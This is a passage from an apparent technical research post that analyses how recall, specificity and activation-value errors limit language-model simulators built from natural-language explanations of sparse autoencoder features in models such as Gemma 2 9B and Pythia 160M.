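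Using a current model as the simulator would probably raise these numbers, but it's hard to say by how much. Increasing the simulator from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised recall by only 0.02, which suggests that the explanations limited recall more than the simulator's ability to apply them did. If an explanation leaves out half the cases in which a feature is active, even an excellent simulator can't recover them. But Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got higher simulation scores than Llama 70B from the same explanations, so the choice of simulator matters for some tasks. Stronger explainers might also help, although in the same study Claude's explanations didn't score much higher than Llama's, and both were about as good as a human's.

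### Strong features are easier to find

In the Gemma test, recall was higher for stronger activations, which is fortunate because strongly active features matter most. Paulo and colleagues had already found that accuracy falls as activations get weaker, and falls faster for explanations written only from the passages that activate the feature most strongly.

One possible reason is that the explanations describe the strong activations and neglect the weak ones. But weak activations are also harder to recognise without any explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2026) used an intruder test, in which the evaluator has to find which of five passages doesn't activate a feature. They took the test themselves on 105 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and averaged 64% accuracy overall and 78% on the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Language models also did worse on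 weak activations, though still clearly better than chance, and for the most interpretable features their accuracy on weak activations stayed above 75%. Weak activations therefore contain a pattern that a better explanation could describe, but for many features that pattern is faint.

Some of the weak activations may be spurious and not worth describing. Gao and colleagues compared token-pattern explanations for TopK and ReLU dictionaries with the same number of features and similar sparsity. Recall was more than 1.5 times as high for the TopK dictionaries, while precision was at most about 10% lower. They take this as evidence that TopK dictionaries have fewer spurious activations. Part of a simulator's recall problem may therefore come from the dictionary, and a different training method could reduce it without changing how the explanations are written.

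Because simulators find strong features more often than weak ones, plain recall probably understates how much of the activation they capture. For the invented token with 50 active features, a simulator might find each of the 5 strongest with probability 0.9, each of the next 15 with probability 0.6, and each of the remaining 30 with probability 0.25. Its plain recall would average 42%, the same as Llama 8B's with explanations from all activation levels, but its recall weighted by squared activation would average 68%. This would help explain why EleutherAI found that identifying less than half of the active features can be enough for the model to generate coherent text.

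### When a strong feature goes missing

However, the same invented simulator misses at least one of the five strongest features on 41% of tokens if its misses are independent. The average can be good even when there are many such tokens, and EleutherAI's results show how bad those tokens can be.

The researchers spliced in the features that each simulator had found and measured the KL divergence over 1,000 prompts. Methods with higher recall generally had lower divergences, but the spread was far wider than with the full dictionary. On some prompts the simulator found more than half of the active features but missed some of the strongest, and the KL divergence exceeded 10 nats. A uniform guess among 100,000 tokens would give at most 11.5 nats, so these predictions were about as uninformative as a uniform guess, or misleading.

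EleutherAI reports medians because of these extreme cases, but an error budget depends on the mean, which they can dominate. When they do, reliably finding the few strongest features would remove most of the damage, while finding more weak ones would raise average recall but barely lower the mean.

All these divergences come from a test with two large aids, which EleutherAI calls cheating. The test gave each feature the simulator found its true activation and left out every false positive, so the only possible error was missing an active feature. Without the second aid, the same recall would be hard to reach. In their Pythia test, Paulo and Belrose found that normalising the ratings removed many false positives but also set many correctly identified features back to zero. On Gemma, when EleutherAI made the cut-off strict enough to mark only about 50 features as active, the simulator usually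 found none of the truly active ones.

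## False positives: why 99% specificity is not enough

The recall test on Gemma 2 9B removed every false positive before splicing, but a simulator that replaces the encoder has no such filter. It has to rate every feature in the dictionary, and nearly all of them are inactive at any given token. Even a low error rate on the inactive features therefore produces more false positives than there are active features.

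### The base rate

Suppose a dictionary has $N$ features, of which $k$ are active at a token, and the simulator has recall $r$ and specificity $s$. It finds $kr$ of the active features and wrongly marks $(N-k)(1-s)$ of the inactive ones. Its precision, the share of marked features that are truly active, is

$$P = \frac{kr}{kr + (N-k)(1-s)}$$

The table applies this to the two dictionaries that researchers have tried to simulate from English explanations. The last column uses the 42% recall that Llama 3.1 8B reached on Gemma with explanations from all activation levels, so for Pythia it is only an illustration.

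| Dictionary | Specificity | False positives per token | False positives per truly active feature | Precision at 100% recall | Precision at 42% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (131,072 features, 50 active) | 90% | 13,102 | 262 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| | 99% | 1,310 | 26 | 4% | 2% |
| | 99.9% | 131 | 2.6 | 28% | 14% |
| | 99.99% | 13 | 0.26 | 79% | 62% |
| Pythia 160M (32,768 features, 32 active) | 80% | 6,547 | 205 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
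| | 99% | 327 | 10 | 9% | 4% |

The first row for each model is close to what researchers measured. EleutherAI found a specificity of about 90% on Gemma, and Paulo and Belrose found about 80% on Pythia, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the simulator.

There are as many false positives as truly active features when $1 - s = k/(N-k)$, which happens at a specificity of 99.96% for the Gemma dictionary and 99.90% for the Pythia one. Even these specificities allow a fairly ordinary mistake, where explanations cover on average twice as many tokens as they should. The average Gemma feature is active on about one token in 2,600, so at 99.96% the simulator marks it on two tokens in 2,600. At 90% specificity, the simulator marks it on one token in ten, about 260 times too often.

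EleutherAI says specificity must be 99.9% to 99.99%. Whether that is enough depends on how large the false positives' simulated activations are. If feature directions are nearly orthogonal, a false positive with simulated activation $z$ adds $z^2$ to the squared error, the same as missing a feature with that activation. Suppose the false positives have activations as large as those of the true features, and the simulator makes no other mistakes. At 99.9% specificity, the false positives add an error 2.6 times the summed squared activation of the true features, so predicting no active features would give a smaller error. At 99.99%, they add 26% of that sum. Keeping the added error to 5% would require a specificity of 99.998%.

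The lower end of EleutherAI's range is therefore adequate only if false positives are much weaker than true features. If they were half as strong, 131 false positives would add 66% of the summed squared activation, which is still a lot but better than marking no features as active.

### Raising the cut-off

Marking a feature only when the simulator is very confident does not solve the problem. EleutherAI tried a range of cut-offs on Gemma. At 50% confidence, the simulator marked about 9,000 features as active, including about 20 (40%) of the truly active ones. At 99.9% confidence, it still marked about 170, more than three times the correct number, and almost none of those were truly active.

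EleutherAI's post gives the success rate at the stricter cut-off as 1%, which probably means that the simulator found 1% of the active features, or about one for every two tokens. On that reading, precision was 0.3%, hardly better than the 0.2% at the looser cut-off, because raising the cut-off removed 98% of the marked features and nearly the same share of the correct ones. The 1% could also mean that the 170 marked features include a correct one on 1% of tokens. That would be worse than chance, since 170 features picked at random would include one about 6% of the time. On either reading, almost all the features the simulator marked at 99.9% confidence were wrong, whereas at most one in a thousand would be if its confidence were accurate.

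The simulator's AUC is 0.82 to 0.84. Even at 0.84, the average active feature has 16% of inactive features rated above it, which is about 21,000 features in this dictionary. Some active features rank far higher than average, but a cut-off that keeps 50 features excludes any that rank below the top 50. For the average active feature to have only 50 inactive ones above it, the AUC would have to be 0.9996.

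EleutherAI's F1 scores also look better than they would over the whole dictionary. F1 combines recall and precision into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

TP is the number of active features found, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of active features missed. With explanations from all activation levels, the average F1 was 0.24. At 42% recall, the simulator finds 21 of 50 active features and misses 29, so an F1 of 0.24 implies about 104 false positives. Those came from the 1,000 inactive features that EleutherAI sampled for each text. The whole dictionary has 131,022 inactive features, and at the same rate about 13,600 of them would be false positives. F1 would then be

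$$\frac{42}{42 + 13{,}600 + 29} \approx 0.003$$

The calculation is approximate, because an average of F1 scores isn't the F1 of the averages. But it implies a specificity of 89.6%, which matches the 90% EleutherAI reports.

Fine-tuning the simulator cut false positives from about 75 to about 58 per 1,000 inactive features, estimated from the F1 scores in the same way, but it also lowered recall. Over the whole dictionary, false positives would drop from 9,800 to 7,600.

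### Why explanations come out too broad

Gao and colleagues note that the explanation "the word stop" gets a high interpretability score for a feature that is active on "stop" only after words like "don't" or "can't". The explanation is far too broad, but the explainer is given only passages where the feature is active, so it has no examples like "bus stop" where the feature is inactive.

Suppose a feature fires on the word "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "can't". If "stop" is one token in 5,000, and one use in 50 follows those words, the explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall and 99.98% specificity, but only 2% precision. This feature's false positives would hardly affect a splice, because they occur on so few tokens. But if all 131,072 explanations had the same false-positive rate, there would be an average of about 26 false positives per token.

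Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become rarer and more specific. A smaller fraction of the features is also active at once, so the same specificity produces more false positives per active feature. In a dictionary with 16 million features, the size of the one they trained for GPT-4, false positives would outnumber 50 active features at any specificity below 99.9997%.

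But missing exceptions of this kind probably can't account for a false-positive rate of 10%. Few explanations about particular words or phrases apply to one token in ten, even when they are much too broad. Either some explanations are vague enough to fit almost any text, or the simulator marks too many tokens as matches. Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the explanations, but EleutherAI found that the simulator is overconfident, which suggests that it contributes too. A stronger simulator might remove many false positives without any change to the explanations.

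Vague explanations could add a disproportionate number of false positives. If 1% of the Gemma explanations were vague enough to fit a tenth of all tokens, they would add 131 false positives per token, even if all the others were perfect. Discarding the vaguest explanations might therefore be one of the easier improvements. Low detection scores could help identify them, since Paulo and Belrose found that explanations with higher scores also had higher specificity.

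An informal check in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) provides some newer evidence on how common overly broad explanations are. The researchers adapted dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B to recognise AI-written text and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describe the features. They then asked language models to turn some of the descriptions into regular expressions (exact search patterns) and compared the matches with the features' real activations. Roughly half of the descriptions were almost perfect, with an F1 above 99.5%. The other half were biased towards recall to varying degrees, so they covered the feature's active tokens but also others.

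Half of the explanations in the sample were near-perfect, which is better than the Gemma 2 9B results would suggest, but the sample probably favours easy cases. A description has to be fairly concrete before anyone can turn it into a search pattern, and many of the features that mattered most for detecting AI text were active on only one or two specific tokens. Even if half of the features in the 131,072-feature dictionary had perfect explanations and never caused a false positive, the other half would still need a specificity of 99.92% to keep false positives from outnumbering active features.

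Dugan and colleagues also point out that a description can be too broad in a way that no test on the same dataset can detect. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the dataset never contains "Tom" anywhere else. The description will leave out "Hello" and still get a perfect score. It will fail only on text from another source, where "Tom" appears without "Hello".

Gao and colleagues built their token patterns in a way that avoids part of the problem. For each example, their method looks for the shortest ending of the passage that still activates the feature at half its original strength or more. It would keep "don't" in "don't stop", because "stop" alone doesn't activate the feature. It then tests which of the remaining tokens can become wildcards. One resulting pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. But such patterns suit only simple features. Another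 pattern, for a feature active inside strings of digits, had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

### Why the usual scores miss it

Most scoring methods test an explanation on a sample with about as many active examples as inactive ones. This makes the test practical but hides how rarely the feature is active. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and an explanation covers all of those tokens plus an equal number of inactive ones, its specificity is about $p$ lower than a perfect explanation's. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity, is therefore about $p/2$ lower. For the average Gemma feature, that is a drop of 0.0002. F1 over all tokens would fall from 1 to 0.67, however rare the feature is.

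Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 scoring measures for this weakness in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). They took the correct labels for each unit, such as a neuron or a linear probe in a vision or language model, and added random false ones until the total doubled. They then checked whether the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Share of units whose score fell |
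|---|---|
| Recall | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% |
| AUC | 59% |
| Correlation, half the sample strongly active | 60% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.9% |
| F1 | 99.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 99.5% |

Most of the failures occur because units are rarely active. In simulations with idealised units, every measure except recall detected the extra labels when the unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. As units became rarer, the measures that failed the test could no longer distinguish a perfect explanation from one twice as broad. This problem applies to dictionary features, which are active less often than almost anything else researchers try to explain.

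The two correlation rows use the same formula on different samples. Bills and colleagues graded their explanations for GPT-2's neurons on a mixture of strongly activating and random text. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this mixture makes correlation behave more like recall, and they think this is why some of those explanations had high scores but fairly low F1 in an earlier study.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to doubt high scores. It compared trained dictionaries with random baselines and found that the baselines were competitive on four common evaluation measures.

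A uniform sample would solve the problem, but for rare features it would have to be very large. A grader would have to go through about 260,000 tokens to see 100 on which an average Gemma feature is active. Gao and colleagues considered precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, which is partly why they turned to token patterns. Testing more inactive examples per feature would also help little. Paulo and Belrose used detection scores based on 100 activating and 100 non-activating samples per feature. An explanation that makes no mistakes on 100 inactive examples could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, there would be 3,900 false positives per token across the Gemma dictionary.

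### Are similar features harmless?

All of these counts treat every false positive as equally wrong, but marking a feature as active in place of a closely related one may do little harm. A dictionary often contains groups of such features, and the directions for "can't stop" and "don't stop", for example, may be nearly the same.

EleutherAI's matching test showed no sign that the simulator's mistakes were of this kind, but it could easily have missed them. If the test used the same 1,000 sampled inactive features as the rest of the experiment, it included few close relatives of the active features. For example, if each of 50 active features had ten close relatives, the sample would have contained about four of those relatives.

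The base rate is a better answer to the objection. If 10% of randomly sampled inactive features are false positives, most false positives must be unrelated to any active feature. With ten relatives per active feature, the whole dictionary contains only 500 relatives, so at most 500 of the 13,000 false positives can be relatives.

False positives on similar features can still do harm. A similar feature can stand in for one that the simulator missed, but if the simulator has already found the true feature, the similar one only adds error. Several similar features add more error than several unrelated ones, because their directions reinforce each other. Suppose a simulator can't tell related explanations apart, so it correctly marks one feature and wrongly marks nine similar ones, all with an activation of 1. The squared error would be 9 if the nine wrong directions were orthogonal, but it is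 $9 + 72 \times 0.5 = 45$ if the cosine between any two of them is 0.5.

### What a cap does

Keeping only the $k$ highest predictions, as TopK does, limits false positives to 32 per token in the Pythia dictionary, however low the specificity. But each false positive takes the place of a truly active feature, so if $h$ of the $k$ kept features are correct, there are $k-h$ false positives and $k-h$ missed features.

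Suppose $k$ features are active and a simulator capped at marking $k$ features gets $h$ of them right. With equal activations and orthogonal directions, the squared error is proportional to $2(k-h)$, compared with $k$ for marking nothing, so the simulator must get more than half of its choices right to improve on marking nothing. When activations differ, the features it finds must carry more squared activation than the false positives add. This is easier if the simulator finds mostly strong features, as it tends to. But on Gemma, a cut-off that let through about 50 features usually let through no correct ones, and the squared error would then be up to twice that of marking nothing. Paulo and Belrose likewise thought it unlikely that the top 32 predictions on Pythia would be the right ones.

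Quantile normalisation acts as a second cap, on each feature instead of each token. Before normalisation, the simulator for Pythia predicted high activations several orders of magnitude too often. After normalisation, a feature is predicted to be active only as often as it really is. On the calibration texts, each feature then has as many false positives as misses, so its precision equals its recall. This removes the excess predictions but doesn't improve the ranking of tokens. The cap is also imprecise for rare features. An average feature in this dictionary is active on one token in 1,024, and Paulo and Belrose calibrated on 10,000 tokens, so the ten or so highest ratings determine its cut-off.

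### Sharpening explanations with counterexamples

Better ranking requires explanations that include the exceptions, and the explainer can learn these only from text where the feature is inactive. Random text is of little use because it rarely resembles the text that activates the feature. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features, so that it must describe the difference. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They use these sentences to test explanations and to show that existing methods produce overly broad ones. They also report that refining explanations step by step improves them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, do something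 similar for features that supposedly represent reasoning. They insert selected tokens into text and use a language model to help find counterexamples.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed results. In its system, GPT-5 writes competing explanations of a feature and a test text for each. The system measures the feature's real activation on each text, and GPT-5 then accepts, revises or rejects the explanation. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionary features with automatic explanations, labeled one feature in Qwen3 4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The system found no activation on "won't" or "don't" and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For a feature in Gemma 2 2B about locks in multithreaded code, it confirmed that a sentence about a door lock did not activate the feature.

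Han and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from each explanation and counted how many strongly activated the feature. This roughly measures precision, because sentences written from an overly broad explanation will often fail to activate it. On GPT-OSS 20B at layer 23, the success rate rose from 12% with Neuronpedia's explanations to 67% with SAGE's. It rose in all twelve combinations of model and layer tested, each with just ten features, although it reached only 23% at layer 11 of Qwen3 4B. Their other measure, the correlation between simulated and true activations, improved much less, from a range of 0.52–0.70 to 0.65–0.83. They calculated it on passages in which the feature was active somewhere, so it hardly measures false positives on unrelated text.

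Han and colleagues don't report specificity on ordinary text, and nobody appears to have shown that explanations sharpened in this way reach 99.9% across a dictionary. Measuring it would take fairly little compute. Although 100 inactive tokens give little information about one feature, testing 1,000 features on 100 random inactive tokens each would give 100,000 judgements. Paulo and Belrose ran more than 300 million simulator predictions for their Pythia experiment. About 40 of the 100,000 judgements would be false positives at a specificity of 99.96%, compared with about 100 at 99.9%, which is enough to distinguish the two levels clearly.

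## Magnitude: how exactly activation values must be predicted

A simulator that identifies exactly which features are active can still damage a model's predictions if it gets their strengths wrong. A few well-chosen levels per feature would capture nearly all of the squared activation, so the values don't need to be very precise. But current explanations do little to help a simulator choose between levels, and a value on the wrong scale can do as much harm as missing the feature.

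### What a constant guess loses

Suppose a simulator knows when a feature is active but not how strongly, so it always guesses the same value $g$. If the feature's active values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared error is

$$E[(z-g)^2] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - g)^2$$

The best guess is the mean, which leaves an error of $\sigma^2$. Leaving the feature out would give an error of $E[z^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$. The best constant therefore leaves this share of the squared activation unexplained:

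$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{c^2}{1+c^2}, \qquad c = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

The ratio $c$ is the coefficient of variation. A feature with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 has $c = 0.5$, so a constant guess leaves 20% unexplained. If the standard deviation is also 4, then $c = 1$ and the guess leaves 50% unexplained. Values spread evenly between zero and a maximum have $c = 0.58$, while an exponential distribution, with many weak values and a few strong ones, has $c = 1$.

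A constant on the wrong scale is much worse. If the simulator predicts twice the mean, the error is $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, the same as leaving the feature out, and any higher prediction is worse than leaving it out. The simulator therefore needs each feature's typical strength, which has to come from real activations because a phrase like "units of measurement in recipes" doesn't imply a number.

A simulator that also predicts how the values vary can do better. If its predictions have correlation $\rho$ with the true values, scaling and shifting them for the best fit removes a share $\rho^2$ of the remaining variance. The unexplained share is then $(1-\rho^2)\,c^2/(1+c^2)$.

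| Coefficient of variation | Constant guess | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.9% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 19% | 15% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 38% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 66% | 52% | 13% |

Simulated activations that have a correlation of 0.2 with the real ones explain only 4% of their variance, which is barely better than predicting a constant. At a correlation of 0.5, they explain only a quarter of the variance.

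### How many levels a model needs

The simulator doesn't need to predict exact values to do much better than a constant. Suppose it could always pick the right one of a few levels, and the experimenter had chosen the levels to minimise the squared error. The unexplained share falls quickly as the number of levels grows:

| Levels | Values equally common up to a maximum | Exponential values |
|---|---|---|
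| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Experiments on small networks suggest that 16 to 32 levels are enough for each activation value. *SPARLING* (2023), which trains networks with extremely sparse internal activations, sorted the nonzero activations into bins of equal count and found that 16 bins were enough to keep the change in accuracy to about 0.1% or less. Rounding mattered less in networks with fewer active units. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a way to send activations in as few bits as possible, and lower the precision of the feature values until the error exceeds a set tolerance. For images of handwritten digits, using about 5 bits (32 levels) per active feature changed the mean squared error by only 0.0001, against a tolerance of 0.015.

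Neither experiment used a language model. For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues assume 7 bits per value without testing whether fewer would be enough. Their dictionary has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on an average token. Identifying one active feature takes $\log_2 25{,}000 = 14.6$ bits, so for each token, specifying which features are active takes about 950 bits and specifying how strongly takes 455. Which features are active therefore accounts for two-thirds of the description even at this generous precision, and would account for almost four-fifths at 4 bits per value.

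The most extreme form of rounding keeps only whether a feature is on or off. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained dictionaries for the SmolLM2 models with every activation restricted to 0 or 1. This is less disruptive than rounding the activations of an existing dictionary, because the feature directions can adapt during training. The binary dictionaries still raised the loss more than ordinary ones when spliced into the models.

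The binary dictionaries also contained more features that were active extremely often. In one layer of SmolLM2 135M, the most common binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. These very common features tended to be hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suspect that they carry information that an ordinary dictionary would store in the strength of its activations. Binary features had better explanation scores on average, but in the 135M model this advantage disappeared when features were weighted by how often they were active. In a single training run on the 1.7B model, binary features scored higher with or without this weighting.

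*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports more favorable results for binary activations. Its binary autoencoder showed no significant difference in reconstruction loss from the baselines and had fewer features that are active very often. The training objective explicitly discourages such features, which may account for some of the disagreement. But the comparison used reconstruction loss rather than next-token loss, so it doesn't show that a language model would predict text equally well with binary activations.

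Sometimes later layers depend on the strength of an activation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, studied a small model trained on Python code that has to decide whether to close one list or two. The model stores the nesting depth in the strength of a single channel, and a later attention head checks whether it is above a threshold. Two activation levels would be enough for this task, but only if the boundary between them were in the right place. A natural explanation of the channel, "depth of list nesting", would give wrong values on long lists because the model computes the depth by averaging over the preceding tokens. The activation therefore shrinks as the text gets longer, even when the depth stays the same.

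Working with ordinary dictionaries, Gao and colleagues kept the features that the encoder had selected and adjusted only their values to reconstruct the activation more accurately. This noticeably reduced both the squared error and the next-token loss. The values rose on average in ReLU dictionaries, whose sparsity penalty makes activations too small, but not in TopK dictionaries, where the adjustments were also smaller. So even a simulator that perfectly reproduced the encoder's values might not give the best values for the splice, especially with a ReLU dictionary.

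### How well explanations predict values

EleutherAI tested how well a simulator, apparently Llama 3.1 8B, predicted activation values in Gemma 2 9B's layer 11 dictionary. The simulator rated only features that were actually active, using the same 0-to-9 scale as in the Pythia experiment. The researchers compared its ratings with the true activation values, rescaled to the same range, and with the quantiles of those values, which measure how high each value is within its distribution.

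| Passages behind the explanations | Score in the prompt | Correlation with value | Correlation with quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activation levels | None | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Strongest only | None | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| All activation levels | Fuzzing | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| All activation levels | Detection | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Higher ratings corresponded to higher activations on average, but the spread was far too large to predict individual values. The best correlation, 0.21, accounts for only 4.4% of the variance. At $c = 1$, this would cut the unexplained share from 50% to 48%.

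Explanations written from only the strongest passages did best here, although they had lower recall than explanations from all activation levels. Perhaps they describe very strong activations, so a close match is a better sign of strength. Giving the simulator explanation scores had raised recall substantially but made almost no difference here.

This kind of rating task also assumes that a stronger activation means a better match with the explanation. Quirke and colleagues describe an exception in an ordinary SmolLM2 dictionary, a feature whose stronger activations occur inside documentation strings in Python code, while its weaker ones occur in a wide range of text that isn't code. The feature's strong and weak activations differ partly in meaning, so an explanation that covers only the code can't predict the weak values.

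EleutherAI doesn't say whether the correlations pool activations from different features, but they almost certainly do. The recall test used a little over 1,000 texts with about 50 active features each, or around 50,000 activations for 131,000 features. Most features would therefore appear once or not at all, which is too few times to calculate a separate correlation for each.

A correlation pooled across features can be high even if the simulator can't tell strong from weak activations of any one feature. Suppose one feature has activations between 10 and 12, and another between 1 and 3. If a simulator always rates the first one 7 and the second one 2, its pooled correlation will be high because it distinguishes the two features. Distinguishing them doesn't improve a splice if the experimenter already knows each feature's mean.

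The correlation with quantiles is more informative if EleutherAI computed the quantiles within each feature. Every feature's quantiles then have the same average, so knowing which features are typically strong doesn't raise the correlation. The correlations of 0.08 to 0.11 account for only about 1% of the variance. They may slightly understate the simulator's ability, because pooling also adds noise when some explanations get higher ratings in general. If half of the variation in ratings came from such differences, a pooled correlation of 0.11 would mean a correlation of 0.16 within features, which is still very weak.

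### Why simulation scores look much better

Researchers who grade explanations by simulation usually report far higher correlations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text for a layer 8 dictionary on Pythia 160M, using Gemini Flash to score the explanations.

The newer simulator may account for part of the gap, but the two tests also measure different things. The usual score covers every token, including those where the feature is inactive, so a simulator can score well by predicting where the feature is active, even if it can't predict how strongly. If it identifies every active token and assigns them all the same value, its correlation for a rare feature is about $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, which is 0.89 at $c = 0.5$ and 0.71 at $c = 1$.

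These scores also don't reliably identify the features whose values are easiest to predict. van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features on different random draws of example passages and measured how much of the variation came from stable differences between features. They estimated that share at about zero for both Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a larger open model. A feature that scored well on one draw was no more likely than any other to score well on the next, even though the average scores barely changed.

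### Fitting a scale

Ratings need to be converted into each feature's own units before decoding. The least-squares scale that Gao and colleagues use for their token patterns is the simplest way to do this. Let $s$ be the simulated value on a token and $a$ the true one, with both usually zero. The mean squared error after multiplying $s$ by a constant $\beta$ is

$$E[(\beta s - a)^2] = \beta^2 E[s^2] - 2\beta E[sa] + E[a^2]$$

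Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best scale and the error that remains:

$$\beta = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}, \qquad \text{error} = E[a^2] - \frac{E[sa]^2}{E[s^2]}$$

For a single feature, the error on the data used for fitting can't exceed $E[a^2]$, the error from leaving the feature out, because the fit sets $\beta$ to zero if the simulation is useless.

The scale corrects the units and also shrinks when there are false positives, which increase $E[s^2]$ but not $E[sa]$. Suppose a simulator gives a value of 1 on 100 tokens, but the feature is active on only 50 of them, with a mean of 4. The scale is then $50 \times 4 / 100 = 2$. The scaled values are half the true mean on the 50 active tokens, but the error on the other 50 is smaller than it would be with a scale of 4.

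### Quantile normalisation on ten tokens

Multiplying by a constant leaves nonzero ratings nonzero, which is a problem because Llama's ratings are rarely exactly zero, even on unrelated tokens. Quantile normalisation sets most of these ratings to zero, because it replaces each one with the true activation at the same quantile of the feature's distribution, which is usually zero. For each feature, Paulo and Belrose estimated the distribution of ratings from 10,000 contexts, with one token rated in each, and the distribution of true activations from 10 million tokens.

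In an invented example with ten tokens, the recipe feature is active on three, with values of 6, 4 and 2. For simplicity, both distributions come from all ten tokens. The last column shows the least-squares scale for comparison, with $\beta = 68.0/203.6 = 0.33$.

| Token | Rating | True activation | After quantile normalisation | After least-squares scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minutes | 8.1 | 0 | 6 | 2.7 |
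| tablespoons | 7.4 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| degrees | 6.0 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| cup | 5.2 | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| pinch | 3.3 | 4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| oven | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| bowl | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| and | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| the | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| of | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| **Summed squared error** | **124** | | **64** | **33** |

Normalisation gives exactly the true set of values, but it preserves the order of the ratings, so the largest value goes to "minutes", where the feature is inactive.

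The example also shows a trade-off between recall and specificity. If ratings of 1 or more count as active, the raw ratings correctly mark all three active tokens but wrongly mark four of the seven inactive ones. Normalisation reduces the false positives to two, which raises specificity from 43% to 71%, but it also removes the active tokens "cup" and "pinch", so recall falls from 100% to 33%. The same trade-off was worthwhile on Pythia 160M, because splicing in the raw ratings did far more damage.

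The normalised values have a squared error of 64, compared with 56 for marking no tokens. This is partly because normalisation gives full-sized activations to tokens that the simulator has ranked badly. Fitting a least-squares scale after normalisation would multiply the values by 0.43 and lower the error to 46.

Normalisation can even make the values worse when the simulator knows which tokens are active. If its predictions have the same mean and standard deviation as the true values, and a correlation of $\rho$ with them, the mean squared error is

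$$E[(\hat{z}-z)^2] = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

This error is smaller than the constant guess's $\sigma^2$ only if the correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, it is $1.6\,\sigma^2$, which leaves 80% of the squared activation unexplained at $c = 1$, compared with 50% for the constant. Unless simulators get much better at predicting values, it is probably better to use the normalised ratings only to decide which features are active, and then give each active feature its mean value.

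### Too few ratings to calibrate on

The two distributions are based on very different amounts of data because real activations take much less computation to collect than simulated ones. A single run of the model and transcoder gives the values of all features on every token of a text, whereas the simulator must make a separate prediction for each feature on each token.

The shortage of ratings matters most at the top of the distribution, where the cut-off for counting a feature as active is set. An average feature activates about 9,800 times in the 10 million tokens, but only about ten ratings are above its cut-off. With so few, the simulated feature's frequency on new text would typically be off by about a third. For a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, the cut-off depends on a single rating, and the frequency could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

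The values can be biased too. The simplest definition of a quantile maps the highest of the 10,000 ratings to the largest activation found in 10 million tokens, which is usually far too high. Paulo and Belrose note that estimated quantiles are biased and plan to try corrected versions, but they think random variation in the small sample of ratings may matter more.

Their tests confirm that the sample size matters. With 1,000 contexts instead of 10,000, the normalised values matched the true distribution less well and the loss increased much more. At the smaller size, the cut-off for an average feature depends on about one rating. Using the true distribution from the test prompts themselves improved the results at both sample sizes, but it isn't a fair test of the explanations because it gives the simulator more information about the answers.

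Paulo and Belrose expect that 100,000 contexts would make this extra help largely unnecessary, but they didn't try it because of the cost. It would require 3.3 billion predictions and reduce the typical error in an average feature's frequency to about 10%. The additional ratings would only place the cut-off more accurately, so "minutes" would still rank above "tablespoons".

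## How the errors of thousands of features add up in one layer

The later layers receive one vector per token, in which the errors of all the features are added together. The length of this combined error depends on recall, precision, the accuracy of the values, and whether the individual errors point in similar directions. The damage to the model's predictions depends on both the length and the direction of the combined error.

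### The squared length of the error

Write $\varepsilon_i = z_i - \hat{z}_i$ for the simulator's error on feature $i$. For a missed feature this is the whole activation, and for a false positive it is minus the simulated value. If every direction has length 1, the error vector $e = \sum_i \varepsilon_i d_i$ has squared length

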